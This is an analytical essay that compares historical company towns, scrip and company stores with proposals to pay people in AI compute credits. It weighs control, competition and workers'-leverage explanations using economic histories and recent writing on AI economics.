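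Lurvink tested the control view against the account books of two Louisiana cotton plantations, Theoda and Lakeview, which used both sharecropping and tokens. Walton Dodson, a sharecropper at Theoda, paid the store $5.00 in hay in October 1871 and $3.12 in corn the next April. In November 1872 he worked a day for the owner, George Bennett, who took $1.50 off his debt. At Christmas Dodson still owed $51.81. Over the two years, Bennett credited him with $77.41, all of which Dodson spent at the store without receiving any cash. At Lakeview, by contrast, Antoine Alexander brought in $20.70 worth of cotton in February 1881 and left with $10.45 in cash after the store deducted what he owed.

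Lurvink thinks entries like these show a more flexible system than a simple story of re-enslavement suggests. She also gives practical reasons for the tokens. Coins were scarce, and the war had ruined the South's banks. A federal law of 1862 banned private money in amounts under a dollar if the issuer meant it to circulate like official money, so employers issued tokens that were good for merchandise instead. Bennett's oldest known token dates from 1871, the year he started in business with little capital.

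These reasons explain why a planter might begin to issue tokens, but they do not rule out that tokens were a means of control. Lurvink herself accepts that planters also used tokens to re-enslave workers, and says that isolation, illiteracy and the workers' lack of rights gave the payments "a cruel dimension". Payment in scrip became more widespread in Louisiana after the killings at Thibodaux in 1887 ended organised protest by plantation workers. This timing fits the control view better than it fits a shortage of coins. The account books do not show how freely workers could exchange tokens for dollars, because planters usually recorded every payment as cash. Theoda and Lakeview were also larger and more centrally run than most cotton farms, so they may not be typical.

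### What people think they may ask for

The political sociologist John Gaventa argues that long dependence can affect what people think they can demand. *Power and Powerlessness* (Gaventa, 1982) is a study of Clear Fork Valley, on the Kentucky-Tennessee border, where a British company had owned most of the land since the late nineteenth century. Gaventa wanted to know why people there so often seemed to put up with such inequality.

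Gaventa's answer uses three forms of power that his teacher, the political theorist Steven Lukes, had distinguished. The most visible is winning an open dispute, as when a company defeats a strike. The second is keeping a subject from coming up, as when a company makes sure that no official proposes to tax its coal at full value. The third and deepest is shaping what people expect. In Gaventa's summary, elites over time instilled "a sense of powerlessness, acceptance and quiescence" in the valley's people. A family that has only ever rented from the company and bought from its store may argue about the price of flour without asking why the company owns the store.

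*In Appalachia*, a 1970s *Southern Exposure* essay about the same area, describes something like this in Middlesborough, Kentucky, the company's boom town. The company controlled the banks, industry, railways and a hotel, so anyone who wanted a share of the prosperity depended on it. In 1891 the town held a three-hour mass meeting to thank the company's officers. The boom ended within a few years. The essay treats the meeting as a sign of loyalty that grew out of dependence, but the residents may also have been grateful for a boom that was making some of them rich.

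The main difficulty with Gaventa's idea is that nothing residents say can count against it if complaints are evidence of oppression and contentment is evidence of a deeper oppression. *Now Mining Coal is for the Big Boys* (Engel, 2015) describes how later historians, including Crandall Shifflett, used interviews with former residents to challenge the picture of miners as victims. One of Engel's own interviewees, who grew up in a well-kept Virginia camp, said, "I loved my childhood in Bishop." Another, from a poorer camp, said people were happier then because they "didn't know anything about all these things", meaning modern conveniences. Gaventa could take the second remark as support, since people who have never seen an alternative are unlikely to demand one, but it could equally be nostalgia.

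The anthropologist James Scott made a different objection, that Gaventa had overlooked resistance because people hid it from researchers as well as from the company. Gaventa (2018), in *Power and Powerlessness in an Appalachian Valley – Revisited*, called this one of the most useful criticisms of his book. He accepted that asking only why people stay quiet risks missing the resistance that does occur. The Southern Exposure essay supports Scott. It says residents would often point to a mountain from the porch of a company-owned house and say, "They stole it from my daddy." People who talk this way have not accepted that the company deserves its land, though they may well have given up hope of getting it back.

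According to Greene, Corbin argues that company control of the camps united miners of different races and nationalities in open revolt. Gaventa also finds strong company control, but the people in his study appeared to accept it. Dependence alone therefore does not predict how people will respond.

### Whether remoteness explains the arrangement

The main reply to the control view is that an employer may own the store and the houses because nobody else will build them. Greene, who stresses the companies' power, also says that southern West Virginia had few towns when large-scale mining arrived in the 1890s. The Coal Commission's figures show that company housing was far more common in Southern Appalachia than in the Midwest. If companies had wanted control above all, they would presumably have wanted it in the Midwest too, so the difference makes more sense if they built towns mainly where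 there were none.

The Louisiana case supports part of this reply. Lakeview had no railway until 1895, and its store was practically the only place in the area to buy anything. Lurvink later compared Louisiana's plantations with Dutch peat diggings. According to EW Magazine's summary of the results, *Meer dan racisme en armoede alleen* (2018), the truck system had three basic causes: employers were short of money, workers wanted the goods, and employers could force them. They could do so because of racism in Louisiana and a surplus of workers in the Dutch peat districts. The same store could therefore be convenient for workers and also be used to coerce them.

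Remoteness explains why a company would open a store, but not why it would keep competitors away. Some mine owners stopped pedlars and deliveries from independent shops, and most West Virginia companies forbade miners to sell their scrip. An employer that only wanted to supply a camp without shops would not have needed to do either. A company might answer that it had paid for the building and needed enough customers to cover its costs. That is a real business reason, but it is also a reason to limit workers' choices, even after other shops become available. Distance alone also cannot explain the scrip at Hemphill, a camp only a mile's walk from the county seat.

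Residents can lack alternatives because the landowner keeps others from building, not only because of geography. In Clear Fork Valley, long after the mining boom, a community council spent five years asking for land for homes and new industry. The company owned about 50,000 acres there and would not consider giving up half an acre for a health clinic. By then it wanted fewer people on its land, unlike a coal camp trying to attract miners.

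### Customers and citizens

In the debate about AI, the closest counterpart to the control view is an objection to letting AI companies design the public's safety net. Weeks compares a compute allowance with a government cheque and calls the contrast "the difference between being a citizen and being a customer." People can spend cash on rent or groceries, or donate it to a campaign against those whose taxes paid for it. They can also vote to change a government programme they dislike. A compute stake from OpenAI would give them an asset that does not pay the rent, under a policy the company had helped to write.

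Her model for public ownership is Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which invests the country's oil revenue. She says Norwegians have a claim on it that "no terms-of-service change" can take away. Norway's parliament could still change the fund's rules, but voters choose the parliament. Unless a law or contract prevented it, an AI company that issued credits could raise its prices, limit resale, make the credits expire sooner or replace the model that the credits buy. It could do all of this in one notice to its users, who would have no vote.

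Weeks also asks why executives like Altman are the ones designing the plans. She says the industry offers the plans as alternatives to taxing technology firms. This resembles Gaventa's point about keeping subjects off the agenda. If the public debates whether people should receive compute or shares, it may never get to taxes. Her objection is less convincing against OpenAI's April 2026 proposal for a public wealth fund, because the same paper called for higher taxes on capital gains and an elected government could run the fund. She replies that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was meanwhile funding a political group that opposes state AI safety laws.

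Battelle (2026) writes in *Who Controls the Tokens?* that AI companies won business customers by charging less than their services cost, and that by mid-2026 those customers faced higher prices. They could set a budget or try another supplier, but someone who depended on one company's credits for necessities would find a similar price rise much harder to avoid. Battelle also recalls that businesses once rented time on mainframes, brought the work in house when personal computers arrived, and later went back to renting through the cloud. Dependence on a metered supplier can therefore end when people can own the machines, but it can also return.

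The coal-camp argument applies only partly to compute credits, because it depends on the company having several kinds of power over a worker at once. A free monthly grant of credits creates no debt, and in 2026 AI companies do not make people's housing depend on holding their credits. A person who lost a compute allowance would still have a home and could still buy food with dollars. In the hypothetical economy, an AI owner might issue the credits, supply the food and manage the housing. The owner could then do to a household, by closing one account, what the bookkeeper, the mine and the landlord together did to Fred and Lillian.

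Remoteness would be a weak excuse for an AI company to issue credits that only it accepts, because a company that can credit an account with compute can also send dollars to a bank. The high cost of data centres may explain why only a few companies supply AI, but a company would need some other reason to choose credits over dollars.

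## The view that scrip was a convenience limited by competition

Economists who defend scrip point out that few people lived near the coal mines, so companies had to attract workers from elsewhere and keep them. Fishback argues that this limited how much a company could charge its workers at the store or for rent. Timberlake argues that scrip itself helped make remote camps attractive.

### Wages, rent and prices as a package

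In Fishback's theory, a miner choosing a mine compares everything each one offers, including the wage, the rent, the store's prices and the state of the houses. If mines compete for workers who are free to move, a mine with high store prices has to pay higher wages to keep its men, while a mine with a pleasant town can pay less. Boyd reports Fishback's finding that companies with exceptional sanitation, such as flush toilets, paid about 3.4 percent less.

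An invented example shows why overcharging would not pay. A miner's family buys 30 units of goods a month at a dollar each, which just covers the store's costs. The store raises the price to $1.20, the family cuts back to 27 units, and the store makes an extra $5.40 a month. Making up for the family's loss would take more than that, up to $6.00 a month, because the family also goes without three units it used to buy. If the miner can easily get a job elsewhere, the mine has to raise his wage by that amount, which is more than the store's extra profit.

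Some owners competed this way. In 1916 Jairus Collins, who ran a nonunion mine, attracted workers by cutting store prices "to the bone", according to a letter that Fishback cites. Families who could not easily move would also have gained, as long as the store charged everyone the same prices.

### Why the company would own the store and the houses

Marginal Revolution's *In Defense of the Company Town* (2015), a post by the economist Alex Tabarrok, restates Fishback's explanation of why a mine would run a store if it could not profit by overcharging. An independent merchant with the only shop in a camp would charge a monopoly price, and the mine would have to raise wages to compensate. In the example above, the merchant would keep the $5.40 and the mine would pay the $6.00. A mine that owned the store had a reason to keep prices down, because lower prices saved it money on wages. Economists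 call the problem with separate ownership double marginalisation. When two firms with market power each add a markup, customers pay more and the firms together earn less than a single owner of both businesses would.

The blog Lawyers, Guns & Money criticises this defence of company towns but accepts that a private store might have charged as much as the company store, or more. It attributes the towns' decline partly to labour law, which weakened companies' control over workers and so removed one advantage of owning a town. It also cites the cost of running the towns and the spread of cars.

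Fishback applied similar reasoning to housing in *The economics of company housing* (1992) and returned to it in a survey of American labour markets, *Operations of "Unfettered" Labor Markets at the Turn of the Century* (1997). A company that owned the houses did not have to negotiate with outside landlords, and it denied them quasi-rents, the gains one party can extract because another has already made an investment it cannot move. A mine cannot move its shaft, so an outside landlord who owned the only houses nearby could have raised the rent, and the mine would have had to raise pay to cover it. The economist Bryan Caplan quotes the published version of the survey at length in Bet On It's *Unfettered*.

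Fishback thinks miners also had good reasons to rent. A miner who owned a house beside an isolated mine would have had trouble selling it if he wanted to leave, which would have given the employer more power over him. If the mine did badly, he could have lost his job and most of the value of his house at the same time. Renting made it easier for a miner to leave, but the lease also allowed the company to evict him within days if it fired him.

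Fishback accepts that companies wanted the power to evict workers during strikes, when those who stayed in their houses could keep replacements from moving in. He doubts that this was the main reason for company housing, because strikes were also common in coalfields where companies owned few houses. Company towns were most common in thinly settled areas, as the Coal Commission's figures suggest, and where mining employment was growing quickly. This pattern does not show how much the threat of eviction affected the towns' residents.

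### Scrip as short-term credit

Timberlake defends scrip as a way for miners to get by until payday. In the FEE essay, he says a factory worker in Detroit or Chicago who ran short of money might pawn his belongings or go to a loan shark, either of which would cost him a great deal. A miner in the same position could draw scrip against wages he had already earned, at no interest. Timberlake considers this a perk of the trade and says a company that did not offer it would have had more trouble attracting workers.

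Scrip was also cheap to issue. By Timberlake's figures, 5,000 tokens with an average face value of 25 cents could replace $1,250 in cash. At about 3 cents each, the tokens cost $150, and a machine to issue them cost perhaps another $100. Fancier tokens in brass or nickel silver could cost 11 cents each, or $550. Even with the machine, the company then needed $650, about half of the $1,250 it would have needed in cash, and it did not have to guard a large amount of cash in a camp with few police.

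Timberlake calls the saving a form of seigniorage, the gain an issuer makes because money costs less to produce than it is worth in exchange. He says companies shared this gain with their workers, since the companies needed less working capital and the workers received free credit. He does not estimate how much each side gained.

The company gained less than the $1,000 difference between $1,250 and $250, because it still had to supply $1,250 worth of goods when workers spent the tokens. By not keeping another $1,000 in cash, it saved $60 a year in interest, at an assumed rate of 6 percent, plus the cost of security. Timberlake notes that scrip also made the store more expensive to run, because it gave workers additional claims on the store's capital, and that this offset part of the saving.

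The free credit was also less generous than it sounds. As Timberlake himself points out, miners who worked for weeks before payday were lending to the company, and scrip repaid some of that loan early. This was better for a miner than waiting, but the company decided how long he had to wait. More frequent cash paydays would have helped him as much and let him shop anywhere, though they would have cost the company more.

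Timberlake, a leading advocate of privately issued money, studied coal camps as evidence that people can create workable money without the state. He relied heavily on token collectors' books and manufacturers' advertisements, which are good evidence of how scrip worked but much weaker evidence of how workers fared. He mentions that many children in the camps did not see a real dollar until they grew up and left. He takes this as evidence that scrip could work without government money, though a historian like Corbin could cite it to show how cut off the families were.

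Timberlake also says scrip became less restrictive as mining communities traded more with each other. Companies with several mines accepted their scrip at all of them, different companies' scrip became interchangeable, and some independent stores took it. He conjectures that if the law had allowed it, a few large issuers might have set up clearing houses to settle their accounts and eventually offered something like credit cards.

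### What the argument depends on

Competition could protect miners only if several employers were within reach, miners knew what other mines offered, and they were free to leave. It was a crime for some Louisiana sharecroppers to leave while in debt, so the competition Fishback describes would not have protected them, no matter how many planters needed workers.

Coal miners changed jobs often. In 1921 the number who left a mine's payroll for more than a month was around 115 percent of the average workforce, according to passages from Fishback in Bet On It. Manufacturing firms with fewer than 1,000 workers had almost the same rate in 1913-14. But the mining figure includes people who lost their jobs as well as those who found better ones. How far miners could move is also in dispute. Boyd concludes that they moved within mining districts but not between them, and Corbin argues similarly. Fishback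 replies that many also moved in and out of coal mining.

Miners could compare wages more easily than store prices. Fishback describes how a company might have exploited this by raising store prices before cutting wages when business was bad, and raising wages before lowering prices when business improved. But miners became better able to learn about terms elsewhere. In West Virginia's five leading mining counties, illiteracy among men of voting age fell by more than a third between 1900 and 1920. The share of the state's miners who did not speak English fell from about 10 percent in 1908 to 2.9 percent in 1920.

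Competition also did less for workers whom employers kept out of better jobs. In the survey, Fishback writes that it narrowed the pay gap between Black and white workers in unskilled jobs but opened few skilled jobs to Black workers. He places American labour markets of the early 1900s about three-quarters of the way from complete market failure to smooth operation. Caplan thinks this is too cautious and calls their performance "practically unprecedented".

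### Competition among AI suppliers

The equivalent argument for AI credits is conjecture because no AI company yet issues credits that people live on. If several companies sold similar services, a company whose credits bought too little would lose customers to the others. The companies might also accept one another's credits, as some coal companies came to accept one another's scrip.

Altman argues that giving people compute, a claim on productive capacity, could serve them better than giving them a fixed amount of money. He told The Atlantic in April 2026 that a fixed cash payment "can be useful" but would not be enough once AI upset the balance between labour and capital, according to Asia Business Daily's *Cash Transfers to 3,000 Low-Income Participants Over Three Years*. If an economy grew by 10 percent a year for 20 years, it would become 6.7 times as large, and a person still receiving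 $1,000 a month would fall far behind people whose incomes had grown with it. Owning a fixed share of all computing capacity might let that person keep up, if people were still willing to pay for computing.

This is a good argument against a fixed payment, but it does not show that the payment should be in compute. A government could set a cash payment as a percentage of national income, so it grew with the economy, and people could spend it on rent.

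The argument from competition also depends on there being enough AI suppliers to compete. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argued that the market for the most capable AI models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can serve the whole market more cheaply than two could. AI may appear to fit this description because a model is expensive to train and cheap to use afterwards.

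Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, disagree, mainly because other companies can catch up cheaply. OpenAI spent more than $100 million to train GPT-4, the best model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a much better model, and reported spending just over $5 million to train it. That figure leaves out the cost of the research behind V3, but Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure leaves out research costs too, and that other companies can now copy DeepSeek's method.

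Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every eight months. At that rate, matching a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $35 million after a year and $12.5 million after two. Returns to computing power also diminish, so a company can spend far less than the leader and produce a model that is nearly as good. They say that railways would have been much less of a natural monopoly if the cost of laying track had halved every eight months.

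They make three other arguments:

- **The market is large compared with the cost of entering it.** In their rough figures for OpenAI, a $1 billion training cost and $5 billion in running costs bring in more than $10 billion in revenue.
- **User data matters less than it did.** Companies now improve their models mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and the training process rewards success. A company with many users therefore does not gain an ever-growing advantage from their data.
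- **AI products differ.** Someone might prefer one company's model for mathematics and another's for writing code, and pay for both.

These arguments fit the AI market of 2026 well, since open-weight models trail the leading ones by only months. They are weaker for the hypothetical AI economy, because they assume that a company a few months behind can avoid falling further behind. If the best model could do most of the work of developing its successor, the leader might pull further ahead.

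A more immediate limit is that Goldstein and Salib consider only the market for models. They leave out chips and cloud computing, which they agree are more concentrated, and the effects of one company owning several parts of the supply chain. An AI owner would control the machines as well as the models. A household could download a free model and still have to rent a data centre's machines to do anything substantial with it.

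Strong competition would also reduce the value of owning a share of an AI company. In one of Goldstein and Salib's scenarios for 2045, world output has grown to $672 trillion and each of the four leading AI companies has $10 trillion in revenue. Competition holds their profits to about 1 percent of revenue, or $100 billion each. If eight billion people owned all four companies equally, each person would receive $50 a year. The public would gain much more from cheap AI services than from dividends, although Goldstein and Salib warn that a chipmaker or another monopolist could capture the gains instead. They want policies that spread the benefits of AI widely, but they doubt that new forms of company ownership would do this better than regulation and taxation.

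### Competition for workers and for customers

The main objection to this view is that competition protects workers only while employers want them. In Fishback's theory, a mine that overcharges at its store loses workers it needs. Fishback found that conditions varied with how scarce labour was, and Collins cut his store's prices during a boom. In a slump, when mines were laying men off, an owner had less reason to worry that a miner might leave. If AI did most of the work, employers' demand for many people's labour could be permanently low. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance* that Altman has acknowledged that AI is upsetting the balance between labour and capital and said that nobody knows what to do about it.

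A defender of the competition view could answer that shops compete for pensioners, whom no employer needs to hire, because pensioners have money and can choose where to spend it. AI suppliers would have the same reason to compete for anyone who could pay them. A government could, for example, give everyone a compute voucher and pay whichever supplier each person chose. A company that offered poor service would then lose revenue, much as a mine with an expensive store lost workers.

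The argument from competition does not work for credits that a company gives away at its own expense. If a recipient stopped using them and went to a rival, the company would lose no revenue and might save money. If the government issued vouchers instead, competition could improve what each voucher bought, but it would not make the government issue more of them. People who had never been able to earn a wage would depend on whoever set the amount, because they would lack the savings from earlier work that pensioners can rely on.

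Cellini (2026), in *A Share of the Rent*, makes a similar complaint about the gifts of shares that Anthropic and Elon Musk announced in October 2026. Cellini compares the public to tenants receiving an offer from their landlords and says that none of these dividends "will end the tenancy".

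## The view that losing the power to withhold work matters more than who issues the money

Several writers on AI think the owners of future AI systems might need almost no human labour. If so, company towns are too mild a precedent, because a mining company at least lost production when its miners quit or went on strike.

On this view, workers' leverage matters much more than who issues the money. Even if an AI owner paid everyone in dollars, people would have no work to withhold if the payments shrank. The works that make this argument are about AI, wages and democracy, so applying it to scrip extends it. The argument also assumes AI that can do nearly all paid work, which did not exist in 2026.

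### Why employers and states look after people

The blogger L Rudolf L gives an early version of this view in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The essay begins with the rocket company Blue Origin, which started two years before SpaceX and was much better funded for most of its history, yet SpaceX has far outdone it. L Rudolf L's explanation is that money cannot easily buy talent, because talented people are rare, hard to judge and often unwilling to work for the highest bidder. A company could run as many copies of a capable AI as its machines allowed. Money would then buy results more reliably, and people with only their work to sell would have less to trade.

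The essay makes a similar argument about governments. States treat people well partly because of moral ideas, partly because they can afford to, and partly out of self-interest. An industrial state needs skilled workers, prosperous customers and soldiers who follow orders, so it has to respond when an important industry goes on strike. AI would make states richer but remove much of this self-interested reason to treat people well. A government could still pay everyone a basic income out of AI wealth, so L Rudolf L does not predict that people would go hungry. The best outcome in the essay is something like a much richer, more unequal Norway in which hardly anyone can change their position.

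Being needed did not always protect workers. Louisiana's sugar planters needed cane cutters in 1887, but that year's strike still ended in killings at Thibodaux. Estate owners in Yucatán wanted labour so badly that they used debt to keep workers from leaving. An AI owner who needed no workers would not have that reason to keep anyone, so in this respect company towns are too harsh a precedent. But the owner would also have little reason to house or feed them. By the time the company that owned Clear Fork Valley refused half an acre for a health clinic, it wanted fewer people on its land.

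*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to whole societies. It argues that people keep economies and governments working in their interest both deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting companies, and without trying, because businesses need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Labour has received about 60 percent of American national income for more than a century. If AI did the work, much less of that money would reach households, and both kinds of influence would weaken together. Unions would lose strikes because employers could replace strikers with AI, and sellers would care less about customers with little to spend.

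This could happen while most people lived comfortably on dividends or public payments, and Kulveit and colleagues think economic growth might hide it. They also describe a harsher outcome, in which AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people cannot afford necessities, even though the economy is very rich.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such accounts for assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose power. Businesses might stop paying for better AI if their customers were running out of money, and political turmoil could also slow its development.

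Workers' leverage also depends on how complete the automation is. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) distinguishes AI as a tool, full automation of some essential tasks, and full automation of all of them. Some workers could gain leverage until that last stage. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that if important goods still required human labour, demand for that labour would soar. Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario in which wages rise at first, then collapse shortly before automation is complete. Rising wages would therefore be weak evidence against the leverage view.

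Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, accepts the political part of the argument. He writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that democracy is ultimately backed by the economy's need for the population as a whole. He worries that democracy's implicit social contract may stop working without the leverage that this need gives people.

### Dollars instead of credits

Suppose an AI owner gave every household $2,000 a month in credits for its own services and then, after protests, switched to $2,000 in cash. The household could then pay its rent and buy from the owner's competitors, which would meet the main complaint about scrip. But the owner could cut the cash to $1,500 the next year as easily as it could have cut the credits. A miner whose company switched from scrip to cash gained the same freedom to shop, but he could also still refuse to work if the company cut his pay.

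Weeks would rather have a government make the payments, because citizens can vote. Kulveit and colleagues think the same problem would arise with a government. A government funded by taxes on people's work depends on those people doing well. If it were instead funded by taxes on AI profits and handed out the money, people would depend on it but have little economic leverage over it.

Whether AI could pay for a basic income is a separate question. Nayebi (2025), in *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income*, calculates that AI profits could fund a basic income costing 11 percent of GDP, without additional taxes, once AI was about five to six times as productive as existing automation. The estimate comes from a simplified model of the economy. Even if it is right, it does not explain why whoever held the money would hand it over.

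### A region that automates

People could also lose their incomes in a region that used only ordinary dollars. *The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026), a theoretical paper, shows how this could happen by reversing an older theory, in which factories become profitable if many open together because each factory's workers spend their wages on the others' products.

The region has many service firms, such as law offices and design studios, that use an AI model from a supplier outside the region. Each firm can keep a full team working with the model or let the model take over some or all of the team's work. A team does better work, so the firm keeps more of each dollar of sales after paying for AI. But the firm must pay the team even when business is slow, while an automated firm pays for AI only as orders come in.

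A firm's profit is *bM* − payroll, where *M* is its sales and *b* is the share of sales left after the AI fees. If the owners live outside the region, *M* is what outside clients spend plus what local workers spend on local services out of their wages. Each firm is too small to affect *M* by itself.

Some invented figures show what can go wrong. Outside clients spend $220,000 a year at each firm. A firm with a full team pays it $100,000 a year, and the workers spend half of that on local services. AI fees are 10 percent of sales at a firm with a team and 50 percent at one that has replaced its whole team. Each firm's annual sales are $270,000 if all the firms keep their teams and $220,000 if they all automate.

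| One firm's yearly profit | If the other firms keep their teams | If the other firms automate |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps or rebuilds its team | $143,000 | $98,000 |
| It automates | $135,000 | $110,000 |

A firm loses $8,000 if it automates while the others keep their teams, and $12,000 if it rebuilds its team alone after the others have automated. If they rebuilt together, all the firms would earn $143,000 instead of $110,000, but none has a reason to go first. In Banerjee and Wang's model, the same region can recover or keep automating, depending on what firms expect the others to do.

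In the automated region, half of each firm's $220,000 in sales goes to the AI supplier, half goes to the absent owners, and none goes to wages. If residents owned the firms, they would spend part of the profits locally. Each firm's sales would then be about $293,000 even with every firm automated, which is enough for a single firm to gain by rebuilding its team. But local ownership would not always be enough, because the AI fees would still leave the region. If outside clients spent only $160,000 at each firm, the trap would return.

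Profits also left coal towns whose owners lived elsewhere. A town like U.S. Steel's Gary received its share of the mine's earnings mainly as wages, and some of those wages then left as company store profits. Outside ownership of mines and other resources remains common. Trammell and Patel, drawing on the economist Thomas Piketty, say that foreigners own about half of South Africa's natural resources.

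The comparison fails because the mine and the law offices in the model have different customers. The law offices lose business when local people have less to spend, whereas a mine sold its coal elsewhere and could do well in a poor town. Its owners kept up the payroll because they needed miners, and cut it when machines could do the work. An AI owner who sold mainly to other companies would be more like the mine owner.

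Banerjee and Wang's result is purely theoretical and assumes a region too small to affect what the AI supplier charges. It also assumes that human teams do better work than AI alone, which is why every firm would want its team back. They propose that automated firms pay firms with teams until all the teams are restored. The leverage view concerns a worse case, in which people add so little that no owner wants them back. The trap also weakens if displaced workers find other income. In the example, it disappears once they replace more than 60 percent of their lost wages and keep spending in the region.

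### Work that people want from people

Trammell and Patel expect full automation to cause an extreme concentration of wealth. In the past, they say, accumulating capital tended to lower its returns and raise wages, because extra hammers were worth less without enough hands to use them. Robots that could use the hammers would end this check on inequality. Without heavy taxes on capital, nearly everything would eventually belong to those who started richest and saved the most, or to their heirs.

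The technology analyst Ben Thompson replied in January 2026, in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*. He asks why it would matter who owned the robots if they could meet everyone's material needs, and doubts that today's property laws would survive such abundance. He cites farming, which employed 81 percent of Americans in 1810 and about 1 percent two centuries later. People moved into jobs that nobody could have imagined, including his own work as a podcaster.

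Thompson mainly argues that people want other people. He thinks they would still prefer human lovers to robots, and he expects AI art to make human art more valuable because a person made it. He adds that anyone who expects envy to survive in a world of plenty should expect this preference to survive too.

If Thompson is right, people will still have something to sell that machines can't copy. Amodei is unsure how much work this would provide. He says many people already find AI more patient than a therapist, and that his sister, who had medical problems during a pregnancy, thought Claude had a better bedside manner than her care providers. He thinks some jobs will need a human touch, but probably not enough to employ nearly everyone.

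Even where people preferred human workers, someone would have to pay them. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series that includes a revised version of L Rudolf L's essay, gives the example of teachers. Most parents would want a human teacher, but a state that no longer needed educated workers would have less reason to fund the school. People could still hire one another as long as they had some income. But if a few owners held most of the money, performers and companions would be competing for those owners' business. A singer who refused to perform would have less leverage than striking miners had, because the refusal would deprive an owner of entertainment rather than income.

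### Who owns the machines and who sets the taxes

People who owned part of the AI economy could live on its profits without selling their work, but ownership is very uneven. Trammell and Patel report that 42 percent of Americans held no shares in 2022. Private firms, which ordinary investors can rarely buy into, held 19 percent of American corporate capital by 2025, up from 8 percent in 2000. Wider ownership would probably need a political decision, and shareholders would then depend on the law to protect their shares.

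People who could no longer withhold work might still have power through the vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a kind of corporation for AI agents, argues that people would keep the power to elect representatives and regulate AI. Trammell and Patel think redistribution could even become easier while democracy lasted, because governments would no longer have to let people keep most of their earnings to encourage hard work, and because voters tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages.

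But taxing capital would be harder in another way, because owners can invest elsewhere. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts in two countries. One country raises its taxes, and the investor puts all new investment into the other. The low-tax country then has twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after around a decade if the return is 5 percent a year, or after a year at most if it is 100 percent. They conclude that an effective tax would need countries to cooperate.

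Krugman's *AI in an Age of Oligarchy* (2026) gives a reason to doubt voters' control even within one country. He writes that AI is arriving in an America where a few billionaires already have enormous political influence, whereas in the 1950s or 1960s it would have arrived under strongly progressive taxes and robust regulation. He allows that AI might provoke a public reaction against this. Voters' control is an even weaker reply outside the richer democracies, since according to L Rudolf L only about 13 percent of the world's people live in a liberal democracy.

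Oil states offer some evidence, because their governments can raise money without taxing many workers. *The Intelligence Curse* cites a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and the same autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 in 2010, and most people remained very poor. Eibl and Hertog think rulers like Oman's built welfare states because they feared revolt.

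Norway avoided both outcomes. Its oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per citizen, but the country was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil. Another study that Drago and Laine cite found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. This is more encouraging for voters than the leverage view would suggest. However, oil states still needed people to staff their armies and offices, and Drago and Laine expect AI to make revolts much easier to put down.

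### What divides the three views

The history of company towns can help answer four questions on which the views differ, though it cannot show what AI will be able to do.

- **Were residents underpaid or overcharged?** If competition protected them, they should have done about as well overall as similar workers elsewhere. If the company controlled them, they should have done worse. The leverage view fits either result, but it does predict better terms when labour was scarce.
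- **What made leaving possible?** Fishback emphasises the other employers within reach, while Corbin and Greene emphasise debt, distance and company housing. On the leverage view, even an easy exit is worth little unless someone wants the person to stay.
- **Where did bargaining power come from?** If it came almost entirely from the need for miners, the precedent offers little comfort to people whom AI owners do not need. Power that came from votes, property or public sympathy might survive automation.
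- **What can law do?** A law can require an employer to pay in cash, or an AI company to redeem its credits. Whether it can also secure the amount may depend on how past laws came about, and in particular on whether workers won them by threatening to stop work.

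## Did residents pay higher prices or earn lower wages?

The best figures on company store prices come from the Coal Commission, which surveyed stores in the mining districts in 1922. Boyd reports that company stores charged 4.2 percent more than independent ones in southern West Virginia and 7 percent more in Alabama. Timberlake says that Fishback and Ole Johnson, who wrote a history of company stores, both found almost the same range, 4 to 7 percent.

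The Commission also compared prices in mining districts with those in the nearest city. Prices were about 9 percent higher in West Virginia's New River district than in Charleston, and about 5 percent higher in the Kanawha district. In the other districts, they were the same as in the nearest city or lower. Freight costs explain part of the gap. Fishback notes that freight from Charleston to Mount Hope, in the New River district, accounted for about half of the price difference for flour and 22 percent of the difference for oats.

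These differences were small compared with a family's whole budget. Miners in southern West Virginia spent about 45 percent of their budgets on food, so paying 4.2 percent extra for all of it took a little under 2 percent of a family's budget, and paying 9 percent extra took just under 4 percent. The threefold overcharging that Corbin's sources describe must have been rare by 1922, at least for food.

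But the survey came after most companies had stopped requiring workers to buy at the company store. Earlier figures are scarce. Researchers sent to the coalfields by the U.S. Immigration Commission around 1908 recorded their impressions of store prices but collected no data. The comparison also leaves out camps with no independent store nearby, where a company could have charged the most. Fishback treats 4.2 percent as the most a company store could charge for its convenient location, but that limit held only where families could reach another shop.

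Food prices also leave out what miners had to buy for work. Boyd cites a 1913 article by Lawrence Lynch, who found that companies sold black powder to miners at an average markup of 62 percent. The Flat Top miner of 1895 spent $5.50 a month on powder. At that markup, about $2.10 of this, or 7 percent of his earnings, would have been above the company's cost. Some of the markup must have paid for transport and storage, but even half of it would have cost him more than a 4.2 percent surcharge on all the food, clothes and other goods he bought.

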